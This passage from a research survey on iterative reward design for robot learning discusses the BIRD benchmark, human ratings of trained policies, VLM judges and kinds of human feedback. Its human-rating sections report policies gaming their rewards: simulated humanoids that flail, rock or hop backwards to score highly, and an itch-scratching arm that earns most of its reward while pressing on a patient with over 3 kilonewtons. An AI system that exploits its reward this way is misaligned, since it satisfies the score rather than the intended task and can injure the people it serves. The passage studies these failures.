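| RF-Agent's search tree | +0.08 | −0.06 to +0.21 |
| All five RF-Agent mechanisms | +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.22 |
| A written plan before the code, kept in the prompt | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Combining a reward with the best earlier ones | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.28 |
| ERA-U | +0.21 | +0.11 to +0.32 |

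The first five versions trained 24 to 30 policies per search, compared with 40 for RDA and ERA-U. They also used recordings of an expert policy to check rewards before training. The team dropped this check because it rejected none of about 600 candidates. Current models apparently rarely write a reward that scores random movement higher than expert behaviour.

ERA-U, the final version, uses the written plan, the four-turn history and the checkpoint that scores highest on its own reward. The previous version had the plan but not the checkpoint rule, and was only 0.01 better than RDA. For ERA-U, the team added the checkpoint rule, let training runs finish and went back to 40 policies. Together, these changes raised the success rate by 0.20, but it isn't clear how much each contributed.

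The advantage over RDA is probably somewhat smaller than 0.21, because the team developed ERA-U on the same four tasks and stopped at the version that did best. The comparison on all 21 tasks is a better test. It also included ERA-S, which works like ERA-U but ranks candidates by success or reference reward instead of a vision-language model's evaluation. The team combined the results into Bradley–Terry ratings, which are based on pairwise comparisons between methods. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the team left out the four development tasks, or all seven tasks used at any point in development.

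Not all of the remaining 14 tasks are a fresh test. Four had been in the experiment on the 30 choices, and five are Meta-World tasks on which the published methods already scored near the maximum. The checkpoint rule had no effect on the four Assistax tasks because the team could evaluate policies there only at the end of training.

The two recipes also start each policy from the best earlier one, so the final policy may have had five rounds of training, while a policy from Eureka or REvolve has had only one. This might explain part of their lead over those two methods, but it can't explain their lead over RDA, which starts its policies the same way.

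ERA-U's second place is the more useful result for a designer without a score, because ERA-U beat published methods that used a success rate or reference reward as a guide. Those measures still helped, since ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks and ERA-U on three, with one tie.

### Better policies without a more familiar reward

A search could improve its policies by gradually rediscovering the handwritten reward. To test this, the team used a metric called EPIC to measure how far each round's best reward was from the handwritten one.

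EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since it does not affect the best policy. It then calculates both rewards for the same set of moves between states and converts their correlation ρ into a distance:

√((1 − ρ)/2)

Rewards that always rise and fall in proportion have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, so they have the same best policies. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71.

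The analysis covered Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method and 0.2 for the other three, which correspond to correlations of about 0.82 and 0.92. Random rewards had a distance of 0.65. On MuJoCo, the methods had distances between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

More rounds of search produced better rewards for training but did not generally bring them closer to the human reference rewards. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method. Among the 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first attempts had been little better than random. Closeness to the reference reward had almost no relation to the benchmark score, with correlations of −0.08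 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo.

The small distances seem to conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, who found mostly weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and human ones. But they did not remove shaping, and they compared the rewards on everything the agents did during training, whereas the BIRD team used moves by an already competent policy. Two rewards can be similar on those moves and still differ on the clumsy or unintended behaviour of an untrained agent. For example, a reward that is too high for hovering could look close to the reference if the competent policy never hovers.

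### One model and public benchmarks

Claude Opus 5's training data may also have included some of the reference rewards. The benchmarks are public, and the BIRD team acknowledges that information about the tasks may have leaked into training. This would help explain why the first rewards were already so close to the handwritten ones. It could also make the methods look more alike than they are, because feedback adds less when the model can already reproduce a good reward. On a new robot or task, a good record of earlier attempts might matter more than it did in BIRD.

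The team did not systematically vary the model that wrote the rewards or the one that judged the policies, so another model might produce a different ranking. In MLREF, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut performance on the three test tasks to an average of 41 per cent of the full system's, a bigger loss than removing the pool or the written analysis caused. A weaker model may also need different help from its prompt. All 21 tasks involve simulated control, mostly of robots, so the results do not show whether the same four choices would help in games or in training language models.

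## Human ratings of high-scoring policies

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also includes a small study of whether high scores in BIRD reflect the behaviour a designer would want. Two of its authors watched videos of trained policies and rated them.

### Completion and naturalness

The raters scored most clips for completion and naturalness, each on a five-point scale. Completion is how fully the policy achieved the task, and naturalness is how closely its behaviour matched what the rater expected. A robot arm that lifts and holds a cube, but jerks all the way up, might get 5 for completion and 2 for naturalness.

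A policy can also complete a task by luck. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a robot arm slowly lowered itself onto the workbench, and the target object happened to be in its path. A VLM gave it a much higher score than arms that explored more and failed.

The BIRD raters watched 257 clips from 22 tasks, the 21 in the main comparison plus one in which a robot arm bathes a person in bed. Each clip showed one episode, and the team recorded that episode's score. The clips came in random order, with no indication of which method had produced the policy. But the raters knew what the study was about and knew the tasks far better than most people would. On the five MuJoCo tasks, they rated only completion.

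Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both people, and only 17 had naturalness ratings from both. Spearman's rank correlation between the raters, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau, was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The team concludes that people agree less about naturalness, but the evidence is weak with so few clips. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness. The raters also gave identical ratings more often for naturalness (53 per cent of clips) than for completion (42 per cent). Their naturalness ratings may have varied less, so that small disagreements changed the order more.

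Individual raters were fairly consistent. When shown a clip again without warning, they gave it the same completion rating 84 per cent of the time and the same naturalness rating 62 per cent of the time.

Most policies that completed a task also looked natural. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings. Across the 214 clips with both ratings, the correlation between completion and naturalness was 0.83, partly because nearly all the humanoid clips were rated near the bottom on both.

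### Humanoids that earn reward without walking

HumanoidBench contributed 67 clips of a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl through a tunnel. Nine of the policies shown earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, rating them 2 or lower. The paper describes the robots as flailing frenetically.

Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips, 70 were at the bottom of the scale, so the low-scoring policies looked as unnatural as the high-scoring ones. High scores therefore don't explain the unnatural movement, but the nine clips show that a policy can earn most of the reward without moving anything like a person.

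Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the training might have been at fault rather than the reward. To check this, the team hand-wrote one policy that made the robot hop while facing backwards and another that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the reward doesn't rule out such behaviour. A good walk might still earn more, but a policy that has already learned to hop or flail has little reward left to gain from learning to walk.

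The walking reward multiplies together terms for being upright, standing, moving at 1 metre per second and using little effort. None of them requires the robot to face the direction it is moving.

Rocking is harder to explain, because a robot that rocks in place has an average speed of about zero. It may earn reward because the reward is calculated at each step. Suppose a step earns one point if the body is moving forwards at full speed and nothing if it is moving backwards. A robot that swings forwards at full speed for half of a 1,000-step episode would earn 500 points without getting anywhere. That would be 71 per cent of the 700 points that HumanoidBench counts as success.

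The BIRD team ranked methods for walking by a different measure, the robot's average forward speed. Rocking in place would score about zero, but hopping backwards could still score well if the measure only tracks progress along the course. The supervised searches, however, chose their humanoid policies by the reference reward, so they could select behaviour that exploits it.

The humanoid failures had an average completion rating of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the raters mostly thought the robots had not walked or crawled at all, rather than that they had moved unnaturally. Carrying a package and throwing it can both deliver it, so the difference between them can count as naturalness, but when the task is to walk, the manner of moving is part of the task. The line between completion and naturalness therefore depends on the wording of the instruction.

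### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

In one Assistax task, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. One policy earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the person with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and, according to the paper, enough to cause severe pain. The same policy did badly on a second Assistax reward, which represents human preferences.

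The reference reward has terms for contact force and for the tool's distance from its target, orientation and speed. But a return is a sum over 1,000 steps, so a brief injury may hardly change it. If the reward subtracted one point for each step with excessive force, ten such steps would lower the return by ten points out of a possible 1,000. The BIRD team's own score for this benchmark has a similar weakness because it is the share of steps on which the tool is at its target with an acceptable force. A limit on the highest force in the episode would catch the injury.

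The instruction to scratch an itch doesn't mention injury because no human carer would need to be told to avoid it. The team says more generally that task descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out much of how to do it. They expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The study did not test this prediction.

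A video judge would probably miss the injury as well. In BIRD, the VLM receives 20 evenly spaced frames from each run, about one for every 50 steps. A burst of force lasting ten steps would coincide with a frame about one time in five. Even then, the frame would show a tool touching an arm, much as it would during gentle scratching. The simulator has the exact force at every step, so a few lines of code could check for this better than any viewer.

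### The score, the rater or the camera

Human completion ratings matched the score much more closely on some benchmarks than on others. In the table, scores and ratings both run from 0 to 1. The score for the humanoid clips is the reference reward divided by 700, the number of points that counts as success.

| Benchmark | Clips | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average score | Average human rating |
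|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

A low correlation shows that ratings and scores disagree, but not which is wrong. The averages help because they show whether people's ratings are lower or higher than the scores, which a rank correlation does not.

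Raters were much stricter on HumanoidBench. Robots earned reward for staying upright and moving forwards, but the raters didn't accept this as walking or crawling. The low correlation is probably due to the score, though part of it may be statistical, because the ratings barely distinguish between clips when almost all of them get the lowest rating.

On Assistax, people were more lenient. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the ratings were probably wrong because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the target. A closer camera might have changed the ratings, but it still would not have shown how hard the tool was pressing.

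On MuJoCo, the averages were close, but the rankings agreed only moderately. Several of these tasks depend on how far or how fast a robot moves, which is hard to judge by eye. Showing raters the robot's measured speed would probably help more than showing them more video.

Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer, have easily visible outcomes, and people's ratings agreed with the score on average and in how they ranked the policies.

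The intervals are wide, especially for Assistax, where the true correlation could be zero or about as high as on Meta-World. The HumanoidBench interval is probably too narrow because it accounts only for variation between clips. For the other benchmarks, the team calculated how much the result would vary with a different set of tasks, but they couldn't do this for HumanoidBench because it had only two tasks.

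Human viewers also found faults that the automated loop had missed. The VLM judge had scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The team noticed this only when people watched the clips, and then rendered them again. The team also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate.

### A judge that is less accurate on good policies

The team compared the human raters with Claude Opus 5, which had judged policies for RDA and ERA-U, by measuring the gap between the completion rating and the score for each clip. The human raters' average gap was about 0.23, or almost one step on the five-point scale, at all levels of performance. The model's gap was about the same as the humans' on low-scoring policies and slightly smaller on middling ones, but it rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring policies.

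The team suggests that this could limit what a search that relies on the model can achieve. In the first round, the candidates often differ so much that the model can pick a good one even if its ratings are rough. Later, most of them may be fairly good, and the model has to detect smaller differences just as its ratings become less accurate. Its choices would then become closer to random, and further rounds would add little.

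However, the size of the gap doesn't measure how well the judge ranks policies. If four policies score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the judge rates them 0.38, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53, the gap is 0.42 every time, but the judge ranks them correctly and a search would pick the best one. If the high-scoring group covers roughly the top third of the scale, the judge must have rated many of these policies too low, because there isn't enough room above them for errors of that size. Whether this harms a search depends on whether the judge underrates good policies by similar amounts. A rank correlation within the high-scoring group would test this more directly.

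The score is also an imperfect standard, because a judge that rightly gives a flailing humanoid a low rating will have a large gap. That can't easily explain the whole increase, since the human raters also rejected the humanoids and their average gap stayed at 0.23.

ERA-U came second in BIRD with this judge, so the judge is accurate enough to be useful. ERA-S's lead over ERA-U is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't prove that one exists.

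Having people check only the ratings they feel unsure about would not solve the problem. The raters' average gap was about 0.19 at high confidence, 0.32 at medium confidence and 0.27 at low confidence. These differences are also uncertain, but they don't suggest that the low-confidence ratings are the worst.

### Judging whether a robot succeeded

Other researchers have tested VLM judges against labels that don't come from a reward function. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell if a robot arm's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model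 except the smallest.

The models did best when success depended on an object visibly moving. When it depended on contact, as in assembling small parts, none scored above 0.60. The raters had the same weakness on Assistax. Cropping the video to the part that shows the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

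Navasardyan and colleagues also found that models tend to assume success when the evidence is ambiguous, although they established why in only one model. *OSCAR* (2026) reports the opposite bias for GPT-5. On 100 videos of real robots, half of them successes, GPT-5 recognised 90 per cent of the failures but only 66 per cent of the successes. A designer therefore can't correct for bias by making every judge stricter.

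Judges do worse when they have to describe what happened. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested this on robot videos and found a best average accuracy of 52 per cent. When a robot had touched nothing it could grasp, one model described the robot as having tried to pick something up more than half the time. RDA uses such descriptions to revise its rewards, so an error like this could lead it to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

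### Judging how a robot moves

Tests of movement and style come closer to measuring naturalness. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move in particular ways and compared a video model's ratings with measurements from the simulator. For a four-legged robot that had to trot, a policy trained with L2R got 4.61 out of 5 from the video model but only 9.8 per cent for accuracy. ROOT's policy got almost the same rating, 4.67, but 86.8 per cent for accuracy.

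The video model may have been right about the trot. The accuracy measure multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so a robot that trots well at the wrong speed gets a low score. A two-legged "half cheetah" told to run as fast as possible is a clearer case. Two policies got the same rating of 4.33, although their speed scores were 3.42 and 6.99. As with the MuJoCo clips, speed seems hard to judge from video.

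*NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLM with human raters on animated human figures. Both rated how realistic the movement was and how well it matched a description. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.70 for single actions, 0.35 for several actions in a row and 0.10 when the description specified what individual body parts should do and when. The first and last values come from only 20 clips each, but the drop is large.

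Averages over many clips were more reliable. On the first two kinds of movement, the VLM's average ratings of three animation methods closely tracked people's preferences, even though its ratings of individual clips often differed from theirs. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) also found that a VLM and people ranked three ways of generating robot videos in the same order for naturalness. With only three methods, two random rankings would match one time in six. Ranking is harder in a reward search, which requires choosing between individual policies based on a few runs of each.

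### What judging errors do to training

Even modest errors in a model's ratings can matter a great deal when those ratings are the reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 VLMs rate the progress of robots in 2,831 videos from 1 to 5. The average error ranged from 0.67 points for the best model, which the team had trained for this purpose, to 1.61 for the worst. In separate simulations, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its ratings.

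They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. The reward at the end of each attempt came from a person, their own model or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics.

| Source of the reward | Average error in the video test | Moving a toy monkey: success | Opening a drawer: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
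| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |

The two models' average errors differed by only a quarter of a point, but on the toy task one model produced a policy that succeeded half the time and the other produced one that rarely succeeded. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 40 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance in those trials alone. GPT-5's error also varied widely between settings, from 0.28 on one set of videos to 1.37 on another. A designer using a VLM as a judge would therefore need to test it on videos of their own robot and task.

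## Comparing kinds of human feedback

Besides ranking videos and commenting on them, people can give marks out of ten, demonstrate a task, correct a failed attempt or describe which situations are good and bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on each of these kinds of feedback and compared the resulting policies. A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback. This makes the kinds easy to compare but leaves out most of the difficulty of getting feedback from people.

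### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The tests covered ten simulated tasks: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars. The team recorded segments of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training, so the behaviour ranged from clumsy to skilled. Each dataset had about 10,000 items of one kind of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | How the program produced it | What the reward model had to match |
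|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and gave each segment a mark from 1 to 10 | The predicted rewards in the segment add up to the mark |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher return | The winner has the higher predicted return |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert policy | The expert's segment beats random behaviour |
| Correction | Restarted an expert policy from the state where a weaker segment began | The expert's segment beats the original |
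| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave each group its average true reward | The predicted reward for a typical moment equals that average |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the group with the higher average reward | The winning group has the higher predicted reward |

Ratings and descriptions are numbers, so the reward model learns to predict them directly. The team converted the other four kinds into pairs with a winner and a loser, then fitted those pairs with the Bradley–Terry model.

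This conversion loses information. A careful demonstration of how to lift a cube shows much more than that lifting is better than moving aimlessly, but the reward model learns only that comparison. When Metz and colleagues instead paired demonstrations with other imperfect behaviour, the results were worse.

Simulated descriptions contain more information than a person could give. Someone might say that the gripper should be open and near the cube. The simulated version lists a typical set of sensor readings and the exact average reward that goes with it. With 10,000 of these, the reward model learns from something close to a copy of the true reward function.

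### Results with and without errors

When the feedback contained no errors, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced policies that performed as well as the experts. On others, including the swimming robot and the four-legged ant, policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the kind of feedback usually used in this field, had no general advantage.

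The team then added random errors. For ratings, a noise level of 0.1 meant a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale. For comparisons, the program added noise to both returns before picking the winner, so most mistakes occurred in pairs with similar returns. If returns range from 0 to 1,000, a noise level of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 100. The program would then pick the wrong winner about 47 per cent of the time for returns of 500 and 510, but only about 0.2 per cent of the time for returns of 300 and 700. For demonstrations, the program distorted the recorded states and actions. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude imitation of someone performing a task badly.

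Descriptions were the most robust to noise, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward as noise increased. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections. The team suspects that noise keeps the reward model from putting too much weight on pairs of similar quality.

These results don't mean that a designer should ask people for descriptions. The same noise level may be realistic for one kind of feedback and far too low for another, since a person who can easily pick the better of two runs may have no idea what reward to assign to a set of joint angles. The simulated errors were also independent, unlike those of a person who misunderstands the task.

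The amount of feedback also matters. 10,000 items is far more than Christiano and colleagues collected for a robot task. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of items, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. They treat this result with caution because they calculated the rating bands and groups from the full dataset, but it suggests that the ranking could change with the amounts of feedback people actually give.

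### Combining the six kinds

The team combined the six kinds of feedback by putting the reward models' predictions on a common scale and averaging them. In the main experiment, this showed no clear gain over using the best single kind. The combination matched the best kind for the two-legged half cheetah, but for Walker, another two-legged robot, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse.

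A second version gave more weight to the more certain reward models. Each model consisted of several overlapping networks, and its weight was one divided by the standard deviation of their predictions. If one model predicts a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the weights are 10 and 2.5, and the combined prediction is 0.8. This helps only if the more certain model is also more likely to be right, which Metz and colleagues suspect was not always the case.

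Smaller combinations were more promising. In preliminary tests on the half cheetah, every pair of kinds of feedback that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections had done worst alone, and adding them tended to lower results. These tests used only four runs each, and the team could identify corrections as the weak kind because it had the true reward. Designers who need human feedback because they lack a true reward would need another way to identify the weak kind.

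### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues describe their six kinds using a framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It treats all feedback as a choice. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option stands for some robot behaviour, written ψ(c). If r is the reward the person has in mind, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

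where the sum covers every option c′ in the set. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, r is their average reward. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, from random choice at 0 upwards.

This is the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two trajectories, and the formula behind inverse reward design when the options are all the reward functions a designer could have written. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. The instruction "avoid the rug" is a choice among all the instructions the person could have given, and it stands for every trajectory that stays off the rug.

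Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in the middle. Two rewards seem equally likely at first, one under which the rug doesn't matter and one under which the robot should avoid it.

| Behaviour | Reward if the rug doesn't matter | Reward if the robot should avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive across the rug | 3 | −1 |
| Drive around the rug | 2 | 2 |
| Stop before the rug | 0 | 0 |

Suppose β = 1 and the owner compares the two routes and prefers the one around the rug. The probability of this choice is 27 per cent if the rug doesn't matter and 95 per cent if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot should avoid the rug rises from 50 to 78 per cent.

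Suppose instead that the owner can either switch the robot off as it is about to drive onto the rug or let it continue, and switches it off. The owner would do this with probability 0.05 if the rug doesn't matter and 0.73 if it does, so the probability that the robot should avoid the rug rises to 94 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the comparison because the owner gave up the whole delivery to keep the robot off the rug. If the owner both made the comparison and switched the robot off, and the two choices were independent given the reward, the probability would be 98 per cent.

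The method's weakness is that the robot's designer often has to guess the set of options. If the owner lets the robot drive across the rug, the formula counts this as a choice too, and the probability that the rug doesn't matter rises to 78 per cent. But if the owner was in another room, they made no choice and the conclusion is baseless. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a worse reward.

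One can also use the formula to calculate which kind of feedback would reveal most about the reward, to help decide what to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

### How reliable people are

The strength of this inference depends heavily on β. If the owner in the example is less reliable, with β = 0.2, switching the robot off raises the probability that it should avoid the rug to only 61 per cent instead of 94. An algorithm that assumes too high a β will infer too much from feedback that may have been a mistake.

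β probably differs between kinds of feedback, since steering a robot arm is harder than choosing between two videos. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulations and a study with real people. Estimating β from data for each kind of feedback led to better rewards than assuming a default value, and overestimating β could make the rewards much worse. They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations if the demonstrator performs badly enough.

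People's errors can also be systematic. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did compared with what they expected. The same mediocre run might then get a high mark early in training and a low one later, and a model that takes these marks at face value would learn that the behaviour had become worse. Jeon and colleagues instead interpret a punishment as a comparison in which the person prefers the behaviour they expected to the behaviour they saw.

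The grid experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used comments and preferences from real people, but its error rates partly reflect how the method interpreted that feedback, so they don't directly measure how consistent people are. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic error levels for each kind of feedback.

### What a full set of comparisons can reveal

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to work out how far each kind of feedback can narrow down the possible rewards. It proves that a complete set of comparisons narrows them down further than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

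The proof works because the other kinds of feedback can all be expressed as comparisons. Suppose a robot can take route A, B or C from the same starting point, and A is better than B, which is better than C. A demonstration of A shows that A is at least as good as B and C, but not how B compares with C. A complete set of comparisons includes that pair, which matters if the robot later works in a building where route A is blocked. Corrections compare only trajectories with the same starting point, and emergency stops compare a run only with a version of itself that stops early. The complete set contains all of these comparisons and more.

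The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava.
- The person never makes a mistake.
- The person can compare any two trajectories, even if they start in different places, and eventually compares them all.
- At least one of these comparisons adds something that the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply.

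A demonstration rules out any reward under which some alternative would have been better, and there may be hundreds of alternatives. A comparison rules out only the rewards that favour the losing trajectory, so one comparison isn't necessarily worth more than one demonstration.

Larian and colleagues measured this difference on a small grid with two features, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. With two features, a single informative comparison always leaves exactly half of the possible weightings. Demonstrations left the smallest share of weightings at every number tested, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces of feedback onwards. The paper's appendix describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but in its measurements they had not done so by 20.

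The theorem also can't show that real comparisons are more reliable than other feedback, because it assumes all feedback is error-free. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

Even error-free comparisons can be uninformative if they cover the wrong trajectories. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava. With randomly chosen queries, emergency stops led to better rewards than comparisons. Most stops happened just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

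### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Methods that learn from comparisons of short clips usually assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the total reward collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how much return the agent gave up by not acting as well as possible. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

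V∗(start) − (G + V∗(end))

where G is the partial return and V∗ is the highest return an agent could still get from a given state.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. A model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time, which is much more plausible.

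The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would prefer the second clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea by asking people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost one point for each step on ordinary road and two for each step on brick, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned using regret led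 to better policies.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is easier on a small grid than in a task like turning an object with a robot hand. It is also harder to use, because calculating regret requires estimating the best possible future return under a reward that the algorithm is still learning.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, asks what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The reward model then learns the advantage of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action. Without chance or discounting, the advantage of a move from s to s′ is

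r + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping with V∗ as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. The wrong assumption may therefore do little harm, which would help explain why so many systems based on it have worked.

Comparisons of equally long clips can cause problems in tasks that can end early. Because only differences in return matter, these comparisons can't be used to tell whether the same number has been added to the reward for every step. In the example above, adding 2 would turn the loss of one point per step into a gain of one point. The predictions about people's choices would be the same, but the best policy would now be to stay away from the goal forever, like the robot arm that hovers beside the cube. Knox and colleagues report that models based on partial return did catastrophically badly on grids with this property until the team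 added a workaround. The problem doesn't arise if every episode has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length.

Comparisons of outcomes can also fail to show which action is better when chance is involved. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some points or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 points, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without making mistakes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. Even a complete set of such comparisons can't show which action is better, but one demonstration by someone who chooses well could. The theorem of Larian and colleagues treats a demonstration as one trajectory that is better than others. This suits tasks without chance, like those in their experiments, but not this one.

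### Learning the wrong feature

A reward model can also predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that in every clip of the cube task, the gripper and the cube are at the same height, because the arm is either holding the cube or resting beside it. People prefer the clips in which the cube is higher. A model that rewards the height of the cube and one that rewards the height of the gripper predict the same choices. But an agent trained on the second can earn a high reward by raising an empty gripper.

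Causal confusion occurs when a reward model learns a feature that accompanies the preferred behaviour instead of the one that makes people prefer it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks such as feeding a person and scratching an itch. Some reward models trained on comparisons made almost no errors when tested on further comparisons, but the policies trained on their rewards were still poor. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the comparisons and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. Training tended to push policies towards behaviour unlike anything in the data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low.

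More clips of the same kind would not help in the cube example, because both heights always change together and no comparison can separate them. More generally, Larian and colleagues proved that if one environment never separates two features and another does, some wrong reward will fit all possible feedback from the first and fail in the second.

Their remedy is to collect feedback in several environments, chosen so that together they separate as many features as possible. They tested an algorithm for this on two sets of 50 grid maps, ten of which they set aside for testing. Rewards learned with the algorithm led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour on the test maps, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen queries led to clear errors.

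But the algorithm simulates a teacher who already knows the true reward and uses it to select the most informative feedback. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns, as Christiano and colleagues did. Once the agent starts raising an empty gripper, a person can compare that clip with a real lift, so the two features no longer always occur together in the data.

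## Rubrics written by language models to train language models

Reinforcement learning also trains language models, and there too somebody has to supply the reward. The language model is the policy, and its answer to a prompt takes the place of a trajectory. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code, but nobody can write such a check for a good reply to a medical question. One solution is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to one prompt. A second language model, the grader, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is

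(total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Some rubrics also describe faults and give them negative weights, so an answer with the fault loses reward.

### Two answers about a fever

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do, and the policy produces two answers. The short one tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor now and keep offering feeds on the way. The long one has 900 words on thermometers, warning signs, feeding and medicines, and mentions the doctor in its last paragraph.

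| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor now | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding the baby | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises against fever medicine without a doctor's approval | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

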